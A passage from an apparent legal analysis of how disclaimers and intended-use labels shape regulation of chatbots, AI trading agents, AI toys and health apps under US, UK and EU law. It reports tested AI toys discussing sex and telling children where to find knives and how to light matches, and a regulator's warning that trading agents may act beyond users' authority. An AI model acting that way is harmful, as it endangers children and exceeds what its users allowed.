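A hedge clause is a contract term that tries to limit the adviser's liability, for example to cases of gross negligence. Even an unenforceable clause can do harm, because a client who reads it may conclude that there is no point in suing. The SEC therefore asks whether a hedge clause misleads clients, which would violate the Act's antifraud provisions. In its 2019 interpretation of advisers' duties, the agency said that this depends on the circumstances, including how sophisticated the client is. For ordinary retail clients, it saw few if any circumstances in which an adviser could properly use a clause that claims to remove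 rights the client cannot waive. In 2022 the SEC fined Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 over such a clause in its agreements with retail clients.

Chatbot terms that tell users to rely on answers at their sole risk closely resemble hedge clauses. As long as the company is not an adviser, section 215 does not apply, and ordinary contract and consumer law determine the terms' legal effect. If the SEC or a court found that the company was an adviser, the same terms could become part of the case against it.

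The SEC has not been adding AI-specific rules in this area. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required advisers and brokers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology. The general duties of advisers and brokers remain, but they bind only firms that meet the legal definitions of those terms.

### The British boundary between guidance and advice

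The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees firms that carry on specified activities as a business. The activities that need its authorisation make up its perimeter. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation that takes account of someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation.

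A disclaimer has limited power to stop a statement from counting as financial advice. In 2010, European securities regulators, then including the UK's, accepted that a clear disclaimer can sometimes show that a firm is making no recommendation. But if the firm tells a client that a product would suit their needs, adding that this is not advice is unlikely to stop it from being a recommendation.

Since April 2026, authorised firms have had a middle option called targeted support. A firm with the right permission can recommend a course of action to a group of consumers who share certain characteristics, without fully assessing each person. It is meant to help some of the many people who never see an adviser. Mills puts the share of consumers who receive traditional regulated advice at about 9%. The FCA (2026) reports that firms in its AI testing programme are trying out AI-enabled targeted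 support for investments.

EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. As a result, ChatGPT can tailor an answer to one person's finances without permission, while a bank needs permission to make a cruder suggestion to a group. Mills reports that regulated firms complain about this, and warns of regulatory arbitrage, in which activity moves to wherever the rules are lightest.

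Some lawyers think the FCA has the law wrong. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the regulator's conclusion about chatbot users deserves serious scrutiny, but accepts that there are legal complications. This view has some support because, since 2018, the narrow test of a personal recommendation has mainly benefited firms that are already authorised. An unauthorised company faces an older and wider test, which covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. A chatbot company's better defence may be that it does not carry on the business of advising on investments at all, an argument that depends little on its disclaimer.

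Mills recommended that, within three to six months, the FCA review general-purpose models outside its regulatory perimeter, including how the "by way of business" test applies to them. EconoTimes reports that the FCA has taken six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. But Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in October 2026 that it would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

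Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The FCA set no deadline. Rusu was concerned that people cannot tell regulated services from unregulated ones, and the FCA's surveys support this. In one survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. In the same research, published as *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, trust in AI tools was 56%, against 47% for TV and radio.

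A larger survey in April 2026 gave 5,026 consumers a scenario in which someone took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% knew that there was no formal route for recourse. Mills quotes a member of the public who asked whether they would have protection if an AI lost them money, or whether "you signed this secret waiver". A prominent disclaimer might correct such misunderstandings, though neither survey tested one. Users would still have no compensation if the answer was wrong.

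### One retirement question, three answers

Consider a 58-year-old who keeps most of their savings in cash, hopes to retire at 65 and asks an AI system how to invest.

The system might explain that shares have tended to outgrow cash over long periods but can fall sharply, that many people hold fewer shares as retirement approaches, and that fund charges add up. In the UK this is guidance. In the US this is slightly less obvious, because SEC staff regard comparing securities with other investments as advice about securities. The answer is protected because it is general, and a newspaper could print the same words for all its readers. A label such as "general education" describes it accurately.

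The system might instead tell the user to put 60% of the money in a named global share fund and the rest in a named bond fund, because of their age, their pension and their plans. To do this for pay, an established advice firm would need to be registered in the US or authorised in the UK. In the US, a chatbot company would struggle to claim the publisher's exclusion. In the UK, on the FCA's reading, the outcome depends on whether the user asked a general-purpose chatbot or a tool built for pensions, even if both gave identical answers. An authorised firm using targeted support could make a similar suggestion, but only to a group, such as people in their late fifties with large cash holdings. A "not financial advice" line under the personal recommendation contradicts it.

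The maker of an AI agent could truthfully state that the product never gives financial advice and still need permission for what it does. An agent with access to a user's account might move cash and buy funds while saying very little. US law treats a firm in the business of effecting securities transactions for other people's accounts as a broker, and normally treats a firm that manages a client's portfolio at its own discretion for a fee as an adviser. British law regulates arranging deals, dealing as someone's agent and managing investments as separate activities.

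The disclaimer also has little value as a warning here. A warning about advice works, if at all, by making people check before they act, and an autonomous agent gives them no time to check. They can still check if the agent asks permission for every trade. Mills treats this as the difference between a human who approves actions and one who only observes them. In the April survey, 36% of respondents said they would probably or definitely use AI that makes recommendations, compared with 30% for AI that acts with permission each time and 20% for AI that acts alone within preset instructions.

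Trading agents already exist. Mills cites 2026 announcements by two US brokers, Robinhood and Public, about connecting AI agents to customers' portfolios. When a registered broker executes the trade, at least one licensed firm is involved, but the status of the company whose model chose the trade is harder to determine. A user who tells the agent to buy a fixed amount of one fund every month has chosen the trades. But if the user tells it to look after their retirement savings, the software chooses them, and its maker looks much more like a portfolio manager.

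In 2006 the SEC settled a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher whose subscribers could have their brokers carry out its trading recommendations automatically. The agency treated the firm as an unregistered adviser, despite *Lowe*. An AI agent goes further than Weiss Research did because it can select trades for a particular account.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, warned member firms in its December 2025 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them. These firms already have supervisory duties, but FINRA has no direct power over AI developers that are not members.

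AI agents' ability to trade also weakens one British argument for not regulating chatbots. David Geale of the FCA told members of the House of Lords that the key difference between ChatGPT and regulated price comparison websites was that consumers could not currently transact through AI, according to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*. That difference disappears once an agent can buy an insurance policy. On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA told firms to communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026). For an agent, the most useful disclosures would probably cover what it may do with the money, how to stop it and who pays for a mistake.

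### What consumer product safety law covers

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers articles, and their component parts, that companies make or distribute for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. It excludes cars, food, drugs, medical devices and some other products, most of which have their own regulators. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) describes its job as reducing the unreasonable risk of injury from consumer products.

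The Act does not mention software. Software inside a physical product is easier to cover, because a fault in the code can make the product dangerous. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence the alarm by waving could activate by accident. The company fixed the problem with a software update. A stand-alone app is harder to fit into the Act. Someone could argue that a downloaded program is an "article", but the word ordinarily suggests a physical thing, and the commission has focused on physical injury.

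A wellness label can therefore have three different effects on who oversees a product's safety:

- A wristband that is not a medical device is a consumer product, so the label moves it from the FDA to the CPSC.
- A gadget may legally be a device that the FDA has chosen to leave alone under its wellness policy. The Act's exclusion follows the legal definition of a device and doesn't depend on whether the FDA enforces its rules, so on paper neither agency oversees the gadget.
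- A relaxation app without hardware is neither a device nor, probably, an "article". No US product safety regulator clearly covers it, although the law on deceptive practices does.

The middle position between medical device and consumer product may be less secure for the maker than it looks. The FDA does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, so the CPSC may have no FDA decision to follow. If a gadget started burning people, the CPSC could accept the maker's claim that it was not medical, and a maker that had always denied making a device would find it awkward to argue otherwise. The regulatory gap is wider for software in the US, whereas the EU's new liability rules count software as a product.

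### AI toys and companions

An AI toy is a doll, robot or stuffed animal that talks using a conversational model, usually run on a remote server. The toy is clearly a consumer product, but it is less clear whether the commission's powers cover what it says.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report on toy safety. Two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and told testers where to find dangerous objects around the home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short test before sale could miss the problem. Seven toys are too few to estimate how common such failures are.

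US law requires toys to meet a mandatory standard, and makers must have children's products tested by an outside laboratory. The standard deals mainly with physical and chemical hazards. In a typical recent case, CPSC's *ABC Trading Recalls Light-Up Children's Toys*, the toys violated the standard because children could swallow the batteries. Tests of the panda's seams, stuffing and battery compartment would not show whether it tells children where to find knives.

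The commission can also act against product defects that no standard covers. This power applies fairly well to a product that gives directions for finding knives and matches, because the likely result is a cut or a burn. Sexual content and emotional dependence are a poor fit, since the Act defines risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

Labels matter here too, because the strictest rules apply only to products designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger. In deciding this, the commission considers the manufacturer's statement of intended use, including any label, but only if the statement is reasonable. It also considers how the company advertises the product and whether consumers commonly see it as something for young children. The commission would probably reject a "not for children under 13" label on a talking teddy bear. It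 might accept the same label on a plain desktop speaker with an adult companion character, where the label might be accurate.

Health claims could move a toy out of the commission's authority. Paro, a robotic seal that care homes use with dementia patients, is a medical device in the United States because its maker sells it for therapeutic use. A talking seal sold for play is a toy, and it would probably remain a consumer product if its maker advertised it as helping children relax. A claim that it treats childhood anxiety, however, would likely bring it under the FDA's authority.

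A companion app that offers the same conversations on a phone has no stuffing or battery compartment to test, and the CPSC's authority over it is doubtful at best. The CPSC can therefore order a toy off the market but probably not an app that says the same things to a child.

Retailers and state legislators have acted while the federal position remains unclear. The trade blog toynews-online.biz reports in *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two of the toys PIRG had tested. It also reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027.

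## European, British and US state rules that limit what a disclaimer can do

European device law gives a maker's statements more weight than US law does, so in principle a label should protect a maker better in Europe. Newer EU rules on AI systems and defective products reduce that protection, and several US states have passed chatbot laws under which the maker's label has little or no effect.

### Intended purpose in EU device law

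The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. These sources do not include the product's design or the manufacturer's knowledge of actual use, both of which the FDA may treat as evidence of intended use. If a company knew that thousands of people were using its chatbot as a therapist, that knowledge alone would not give the chatbot a medical purpose under the European wording.

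A disclaimer does not settle whether an app is a medical device, because the regulation also counts advertisements as evidence of its intended purpose. A denial in the terms must be weighed against an app-store description that promises relief from depression. The regulation's preamble does exclude lifestyle and well-being software from the definition of a medical device, along with general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it.

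National regulators apply the definition with help from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). This guidance is not binding and has no separate rule for disclaimers. Under it, manufacturers should describe every function that serves a medical purpose and leave no ambiguity, which suggests that a broad "not a medical device" notice would not make up for a vague description of what the software does.

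Under the guidance, fitness apps are not medical devices, but software is a device if its maker intends it to assess, monitor and manage depression, for instance by tracking moods through questionnaires and choosing exercises to suit each patient's answers. A chatbot described as a tool for everyday well-being could do almost the same things, and its legal position would differ mostly because of that description. Retrieving information with a simple search does not make software a device, but a search that uses natural language processing can count if it contributes to a medical purpose. A chatbot company would therefore be unwise to rely on describing its product as a search tool for health information.

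The coordination group also states that risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a device. A chatbot with a genuine well-being purpose therefore stays outside EU device law even if its conversations could hurt people.

The duties are heavy for software that does count as a device. If it provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions, it belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and an independent body must assess it before sale. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A depression chatbot might well end up in one of the higher classes, because its maker would have to consider suicidal users. The EU has no general counterpart to the FDA's practice of leaving low-risk wellness devices alone, so makers have even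 more reason to word a product's purpose carefully.

### The Court of Justice on software, instruments and wristbands

*Brain Products* (2012) is probably the most helpful ruling for makers of non-medical products. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system for recording human brain activity and said it was not for medical use. Brain Products, a German competitor, sued to stop the sales because the system was not certified as a medical device. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose. According to Mondaq, the Court later relied on this case for the point that use in a medical context is not enough to make a product a medical device.

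In that later case, *Snitem*, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) concerned French certification rules for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs, including a Philips program. Lexgo's *Court of Justice finds prescription support software to be a medical device* reports that the Court required software to meet two conditions to be a medical device, one about its objective and one about the action that results. A function that uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses meets both, even though the software never touches the patient's body. Software that only stores or transmits data does not meet both conditions.

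On 2 July 2026 the Court returned to the definition in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank hospital wristbands made by Zebra Technologies. Zebra's promotional material cited statistics on medical errors and explained how good wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German trade association argued that the bands were medical devices and that the distributor should have checked their certification. The Court disagreed, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026). It held that only statements about a product's actual use are decisive for its intended purpose, and Zebra had described the use solely as identifying patients. The bands also had no medical function of their own, since a name badge would do the same job.

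The Court therefore considers what a product can objectively do as well as what its maker states. This helped the seller in the wristband case, because medical-sounding marketing could not make an administrative product a medical device.

The effect on disclaimers is less clear. If the MDR covers only products with both a stated medical purpose and a medical function, a chatbot that can diagnose illnesses would fall outside it as long as its maker claimed no medical use. But Osborne Clarke concludes that removing medical language will not take a product outside the regulation if it otherwise meets the definition. The two positions are partly compatible, because the Court also says authorities should read the manufacturer's information from the recipient's point of view. An app with a therapist's name and screenshots of a symptom questionnaire would suggest a medical purpose to most buyers,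 even without an explicit claim. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot that suggests no medical purpose has a much better argument that its product falls outside the MDR.

*Is my product a medical device?*, from the law firm Sidley, recommends assessing AI products function by function. Transcribing a consultation or drafting a referral letter may be administrative, while ranking possible diagnoses or suggesting a dose is more likely to be medical. If one product does all of these, a single "for information only" label will accurately describe only some of its functions.

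### Excluded uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need independent assessment under other EU laws, including the MDR. Others are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A health chatbot would usually be high-risk because of device law, so a label that keeps it outside the MDR tends to keep it outside the AI Act's high-risk rules too.

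The AI Act defines intended purpose much as the MDR does, but adds the provider's technical documentation to the list of materials. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, so the maker of a recipe chatbot does not become a provider of recruitment software if a manager uses it to rank job applicants. But the provider of a system that is already high-risk must plan for such misuse.

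The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, describe how it would apply this to systems with many uses. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the same use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

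For example, a company's terms might ban using its assistant for hiring decisions, while its sales page shows a personnel department using it to sort CVs. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is high-risk. If the company deleted the sales page and repeated the ban in its instructions, usage policy and technical documents, the assistant would probably not be high-risk, although it could still sort CVs just as well.

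Lawyers disagree somewhat about how demanding this is. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may be hard to meet, since many providers openly advertise uses in recruitment or public administration. The *Digital Health Mid-year Review 2026* (2026) from the Irish firm MHC notes that the Commission does not ask providers to build technical safeguards that stop the excluded use, and considers this a lower standard than the one in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Both views can be right, because keeping paperwork consistent is difficult for a large sales organisation but much cheaper than changing the model.

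The Commission's draft is stricter for election chatbots. MHC reports that a chatbot can stay out of the high-risk category by, for instance, telling users who ask that it cannot give voting advice. The provider must therefore change the chatbot's behaviour as well as its label. The Commission could have required the same of general assistants whose terms exclude hiring or credit decisions, but it did not, which leaves a loophole for carefully drafted terms.

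The Commission's draft is also in some tension with itself. It treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose by definition, yet it uses foreseeability as a reason to include high-risk uses in the intended purpose of a general system. The Commission probably means that a use counts as misuse only if the provider has properly excluded it. A court might still find that the Commission has stretched the definition of intended purpose, which refers only to the provider's own materials.

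Excluding a use can shift duties onto customers. Under the AI Act, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For example, a recruitment agency that builds a screening tool on a general assistant, against the assistant's terms, could become the responsible provider.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's article, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Council has given final approval to amendments to the Act, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 29 June. The amended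 timetable, set out in the European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025), applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty applies regardless of the system's purpose.

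### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their national law, applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and provides compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. It does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost money on a chatbot's investment tip would have to use other laws.

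A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court considers both how the company presented the product, including its labels and instructions, and the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company whose chatbot regularly gave dangerous dosing advice could not rely on a "not medical advice" disclaimer if people would foreseeably ask about doses and act on the answers.

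The directive also bars companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract. A term saying that users rely on answers at their own risk therefore has no effect against a claim under the directive. A disclaimer can still help the company. It is part of the product's presentation, and a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Someone who ignored a prominent warning against changing their insulin dose might recover less than someone whose only warning was deep in the terms.

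The biggest uncertainty for chatbots is whether their answers count as information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the columnist meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue the same about its answers. The injured user could reply that the defect lies in the software that generates the answers, since the company trains the model, sets its filters and decides how it handles a crisis. The user's argument seems stronger because the new directive deliberately added software, but the Court has not decided the point.

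Products already on the market before that date remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. But companies update chatbots often, and a substantially modified product counts as new under the new directive. A major change of model could therefore bring an existing chatbot under the new rules, though it is unclear how large the change would have to be.

### Britain

Great Britain did not adopt the MDR. Its device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, come from older EU directives and take the intended purpose from the label, the instructions and the promotional material. The MHRA's guidance on borderline products deals with disclaimers more directly than the EU's software guidance. The MHRA does not accept a general statement such as "this product is not a medical device" if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims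 elsewhere in its labelling or promotion.

In 2023 the UK's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on writing an intended purpose for medical software. It asks makers to specify what the software does, which patients it is for, who will operate it and in what setting. A vague purpose causes problems later because the maker needs evidence that the product works for everyone the description covers. A company that writes "supports people with their mental health" gives a regulator few specific claims to assess, while leading readers to expect a great deal from the product.

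The MHRA's February 2025 guidance on digital mental health products classifies them by both purpose and functionality. A product for people with depression that only shows fixed reading material or offers a diary is unlikely to be a medical device, while one that uses an algorithm to tailor treatment probably is. A conversational AI system would normally have the more complex functionality, so its classification would depend mainly on whether the maker intends a medical purpose. A plain well-being label still helps the maker, provided the rest of the marketing is consistent with it.

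British law has also put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own compliance, so being regulated as a device is less burdensome than in the EU. The government has long planned to move many of these products into higher classes. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. Higher classes would make a non-medical label more attractive to companies, unless the reform also changes how the MHRA determines purpose.

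In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from using its terms to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and they cannot contract out of this liability. However, it is doubtful whether the 1987 Act covers software with no physical form. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that Act.

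### What US states do to the label

US states license the professions, and some have used that power to regulate chatbots. Some of their laws prohibit chatbots from performing a professional function, some prohibit misleading labels, and others require a label that the state specifies.

| Law | Main rule | Penalty or remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy, including therapy through AI | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
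| Nevada AB 406 | Companies may not offer AI programmed to practise mental health care, or represent that it can | Up to $15,000 per violation | In force since July 2025 |
| California AB 489 | AI products may not use titles or phrases that imply care from a licensed health professional | Action by licensing boards, with each use a separate violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, with limits on advertising and data sales | Up to $2,500 per violation | In force since May 2025 |
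| New York companion law | Companions must remind users that they are not human, and operators need a protocol for suicidal users | Up to $15,000 per day | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Similar notices and protocols, with extra protection for minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York S7263 | Chatbots may not give substantive advice reserved for licensed professionals | Injured users could sue for damages | Bill |

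The Illinois law applies to any "individual, corporation, or entity", according to DLA Piper (2025), and covers more than AI. Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* reports that the law lets therapists use AI for administrative work but not to make treatment decisions or communicate with clients. A company that sells an AI therapist in Illinois cannot avoid the ban by saying the product is not a substitute for professional care, because the state prohibits the service with or without a disclaimer.

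An exception in the Illinois law makes a product's label matter again. The law does not cover self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. A company could describe its chatbot as interactive self-help, and the state would then have to show that the description was false. The exception makes sense for books and worksheets, which Illinois had no reason to ban, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that asks about a user's childhood and suggests exercises for panic attacks.

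Nevada's law covers both what an AI system does and what its maker claims about it. The test for what the system does is whether it provides something that would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, so the maker cannot avoid the law by calling the service coaching. But the ban on providing such care applies only to AI that a company has specifically programmed to provide it. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it programmed the system for conversation in general, so design matters as much in Nevada as it does under the FDA's regulation.

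AB 489 is narrower. It extends California's existing ban on using professional titles without a licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. It applies to what the AI system does as well as to its advertising, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a licensed psychologist could put its company in breach even if the company's website stated that it was not one. The rule would also cover many customised versions of ChatGPT with healthcare titles in their names. However, a chatbot that gives the same advice without using the title complies.

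Utah allows chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist but requires a notice. The law applies if the supplier represents that the chatbot can help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe it can, so a company cannot avoid the notice simply by denying that it offers therapy. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*, published by AEI, a think tank sceptical of heavy regulation, presents Utah's approach as the alternative to prohibition because it keeps users informed and lets companies continue developing products.

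Whether the New York and California companion laws cover a system depends mostly on what it can do. California's SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Labeling a system "for entertainment only" does not take it out of that definition. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. These states require their own disclaimer, but it is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, not a warning that the machine's advice may be wrong.

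New York's bill S7263 would limit disclaimers the most. It would bar chatbot owners from letting a chatbot give a substantive response that, if a person gave it, would amount to unlicensed practice of medicine, psychology, law or various other professions. Owners could not escape liability merely by telling users they were talking to a chatbot. The bill does not specifically mention "not medical advice" lines, but such a line would be a weak defence because the prohibited act is giving the advice.

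The case for S7263 is that companies profit from professional advice while their terms leave users with the whole risk. The objection is that licensing laws are unclear in borderline cases. A lawyer explaining what a lease clause usually means may be practising law or teaching it, depending on the circumstances. A company facing damages might block useful general answers about rent disputes or drug side effects, and people who cannot afford a professional would lose the most.

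### Federal law above the states

Congress can override state law, and the technology industry has asked it to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

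Federal device law blocked state damages claims in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, and it might also limit state rules on AI products. If the FDA authorised an AI therapy product, its maker could argue that federal law prevents Illinois from banning it. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on the type of FDA review and on whether a court saw the Illinois law as regulating the device or the profession.

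### The free-speech objection

Laws that restrict what a chatbot may tell its users are open to challenge under the First Amendment. AEI's article raised this possibility while a talk therapy case was before the Supreme Court, and suggested that the decision could show how to challenge the Illinois ban.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a Colorado law regulated speech as applied to Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only conversation in her work. The law prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was undergoing gender transition. The lower courts had treated it as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling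 it treatment. Because the law permitted one viewpoint and prohibited another, the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, under which the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Companies soon used the ruling against other kinds of regulation. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes a suit by xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the law regulated speech based on its content because it covered AI outputs about jobs, credit and housing but not about protein folding. Colorado repealed the provisions in May 2026, so the suit may never produce a ruling. A chatbot company could make the same argument against Illinois's law, which restricts conversations meant to improve someone's mental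 health but not conversations about cooking.

The states can reasonably reply that Illinois does not favour one view of mental health over another, whereas the decision in *Chiles* depended on viewpoint discrimination. Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question, as Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, and a rule that therapists must have a licence is a rule about qualifications.

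That reply has weak points. The Court noted that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976, so Illinois cannot claim a long tradition of licensing talk therapy. Software also cannot qualify for a licence, so the rule looks more like a ban on a kind of speech than a test of competence. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, or whether the right belongs to the company or to the user who wants the answer.

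California's AB 489 is easier to defend under the First Amendment. The government may restrict fraud without facing strict scrutiny, and falsely implying that a doctor is answering comes close to fraud. The notice laws are fairly safe as well, because the Supreme Court gives states more room to require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and "You are talking to an AI" easily qualifies. SB 243 also requires companies to state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which a company could more plausibly dispute.

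The Court rejected Colorado's comparison of its law to malpractice suits because a patient suing for malpractice must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves more room for speech. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's commentary on *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Court's earlier leading case on professional speech had not involved talk therapy, so *Chiles* extended the protection. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that professional regulation is about "competence, not debate" and warned that the ruling could weaken states' power to regulate medical care at all.

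S7263 would require users to prove actual damage, as in a malpractice case, but like Colorado's law, it prohibits the advice itself, however careful it is. New York could reduce the constitutional risk by making companies liable only for careless advice, while still preventing them from using a disclaimer to avoid that liability.

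## Court rulings on products whose labels deny their real use

American judges classified products despite labels that denied their real use decades before companies sold chatbots. Most of these rulings concern drugs, but the legal definitions of drugs and devices both depend on intended use, in almost the same words, so the reasoning can apply to software too.

### Incense, potpourri and research chemicals

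The Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Storage Spaces Designated Nos. 8 and 49* (1985) concerned two linked Californian companies whose catalogues listed their products as incense. The products' names hinted at cocaine, and some packets carried the words "if ingested or inhaled, may cause stimulation", worded as a caution but likely to attract the buyers the companies wanted. An FDA inspector also had evidence that the general manager of one company had admitted selling cocaine substitutes, and that police had found an employee with about 2,000 leaflets headed "Cocaine" that offered a synthetic version at 25% below the street price.

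The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the vendor's intent is key to whether a product is a drug. A court may infer that intent from labels, promotional material, advertising or "any other relevant source". In a footnote that a later court quoted, it added that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask" what the vendor is doing.

Despite that language, the judges decided only that the FDA had good enough grounds for its search warrants, not that the incense was a drug. More than a year later, no criminal charges were pending against the companies, according to the Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *NESCCO, Inc., and Balarama's Enterprises, Inc. v. United States of America* (1986).

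The Ninth Circuit decided *USA v. Galecki* (2023) after a full trial. Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie ran Zencense, a company with about 140 employees that sold plant material containing a synthetic cannabinoid, a chemical that imitates the effects of cannabis. The company called it potpourri and labelled the packets "not for human consumption". Federal law treats a close chemical relative of a banned drug as banned only to the extent that it is intended for human consumption. The label therefore denied a fact that prosecutors had to prove, much as a chatbot's "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" disclaimer denies a fact that the FDA would have to prove.

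The prosecutors had plenty of other evidence:

- Zencense charged about $7.50 a gram, more than 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri.
- It sold mainly to smoke shops, and its sales script told callers to end the call if a shop did not sell pipes.
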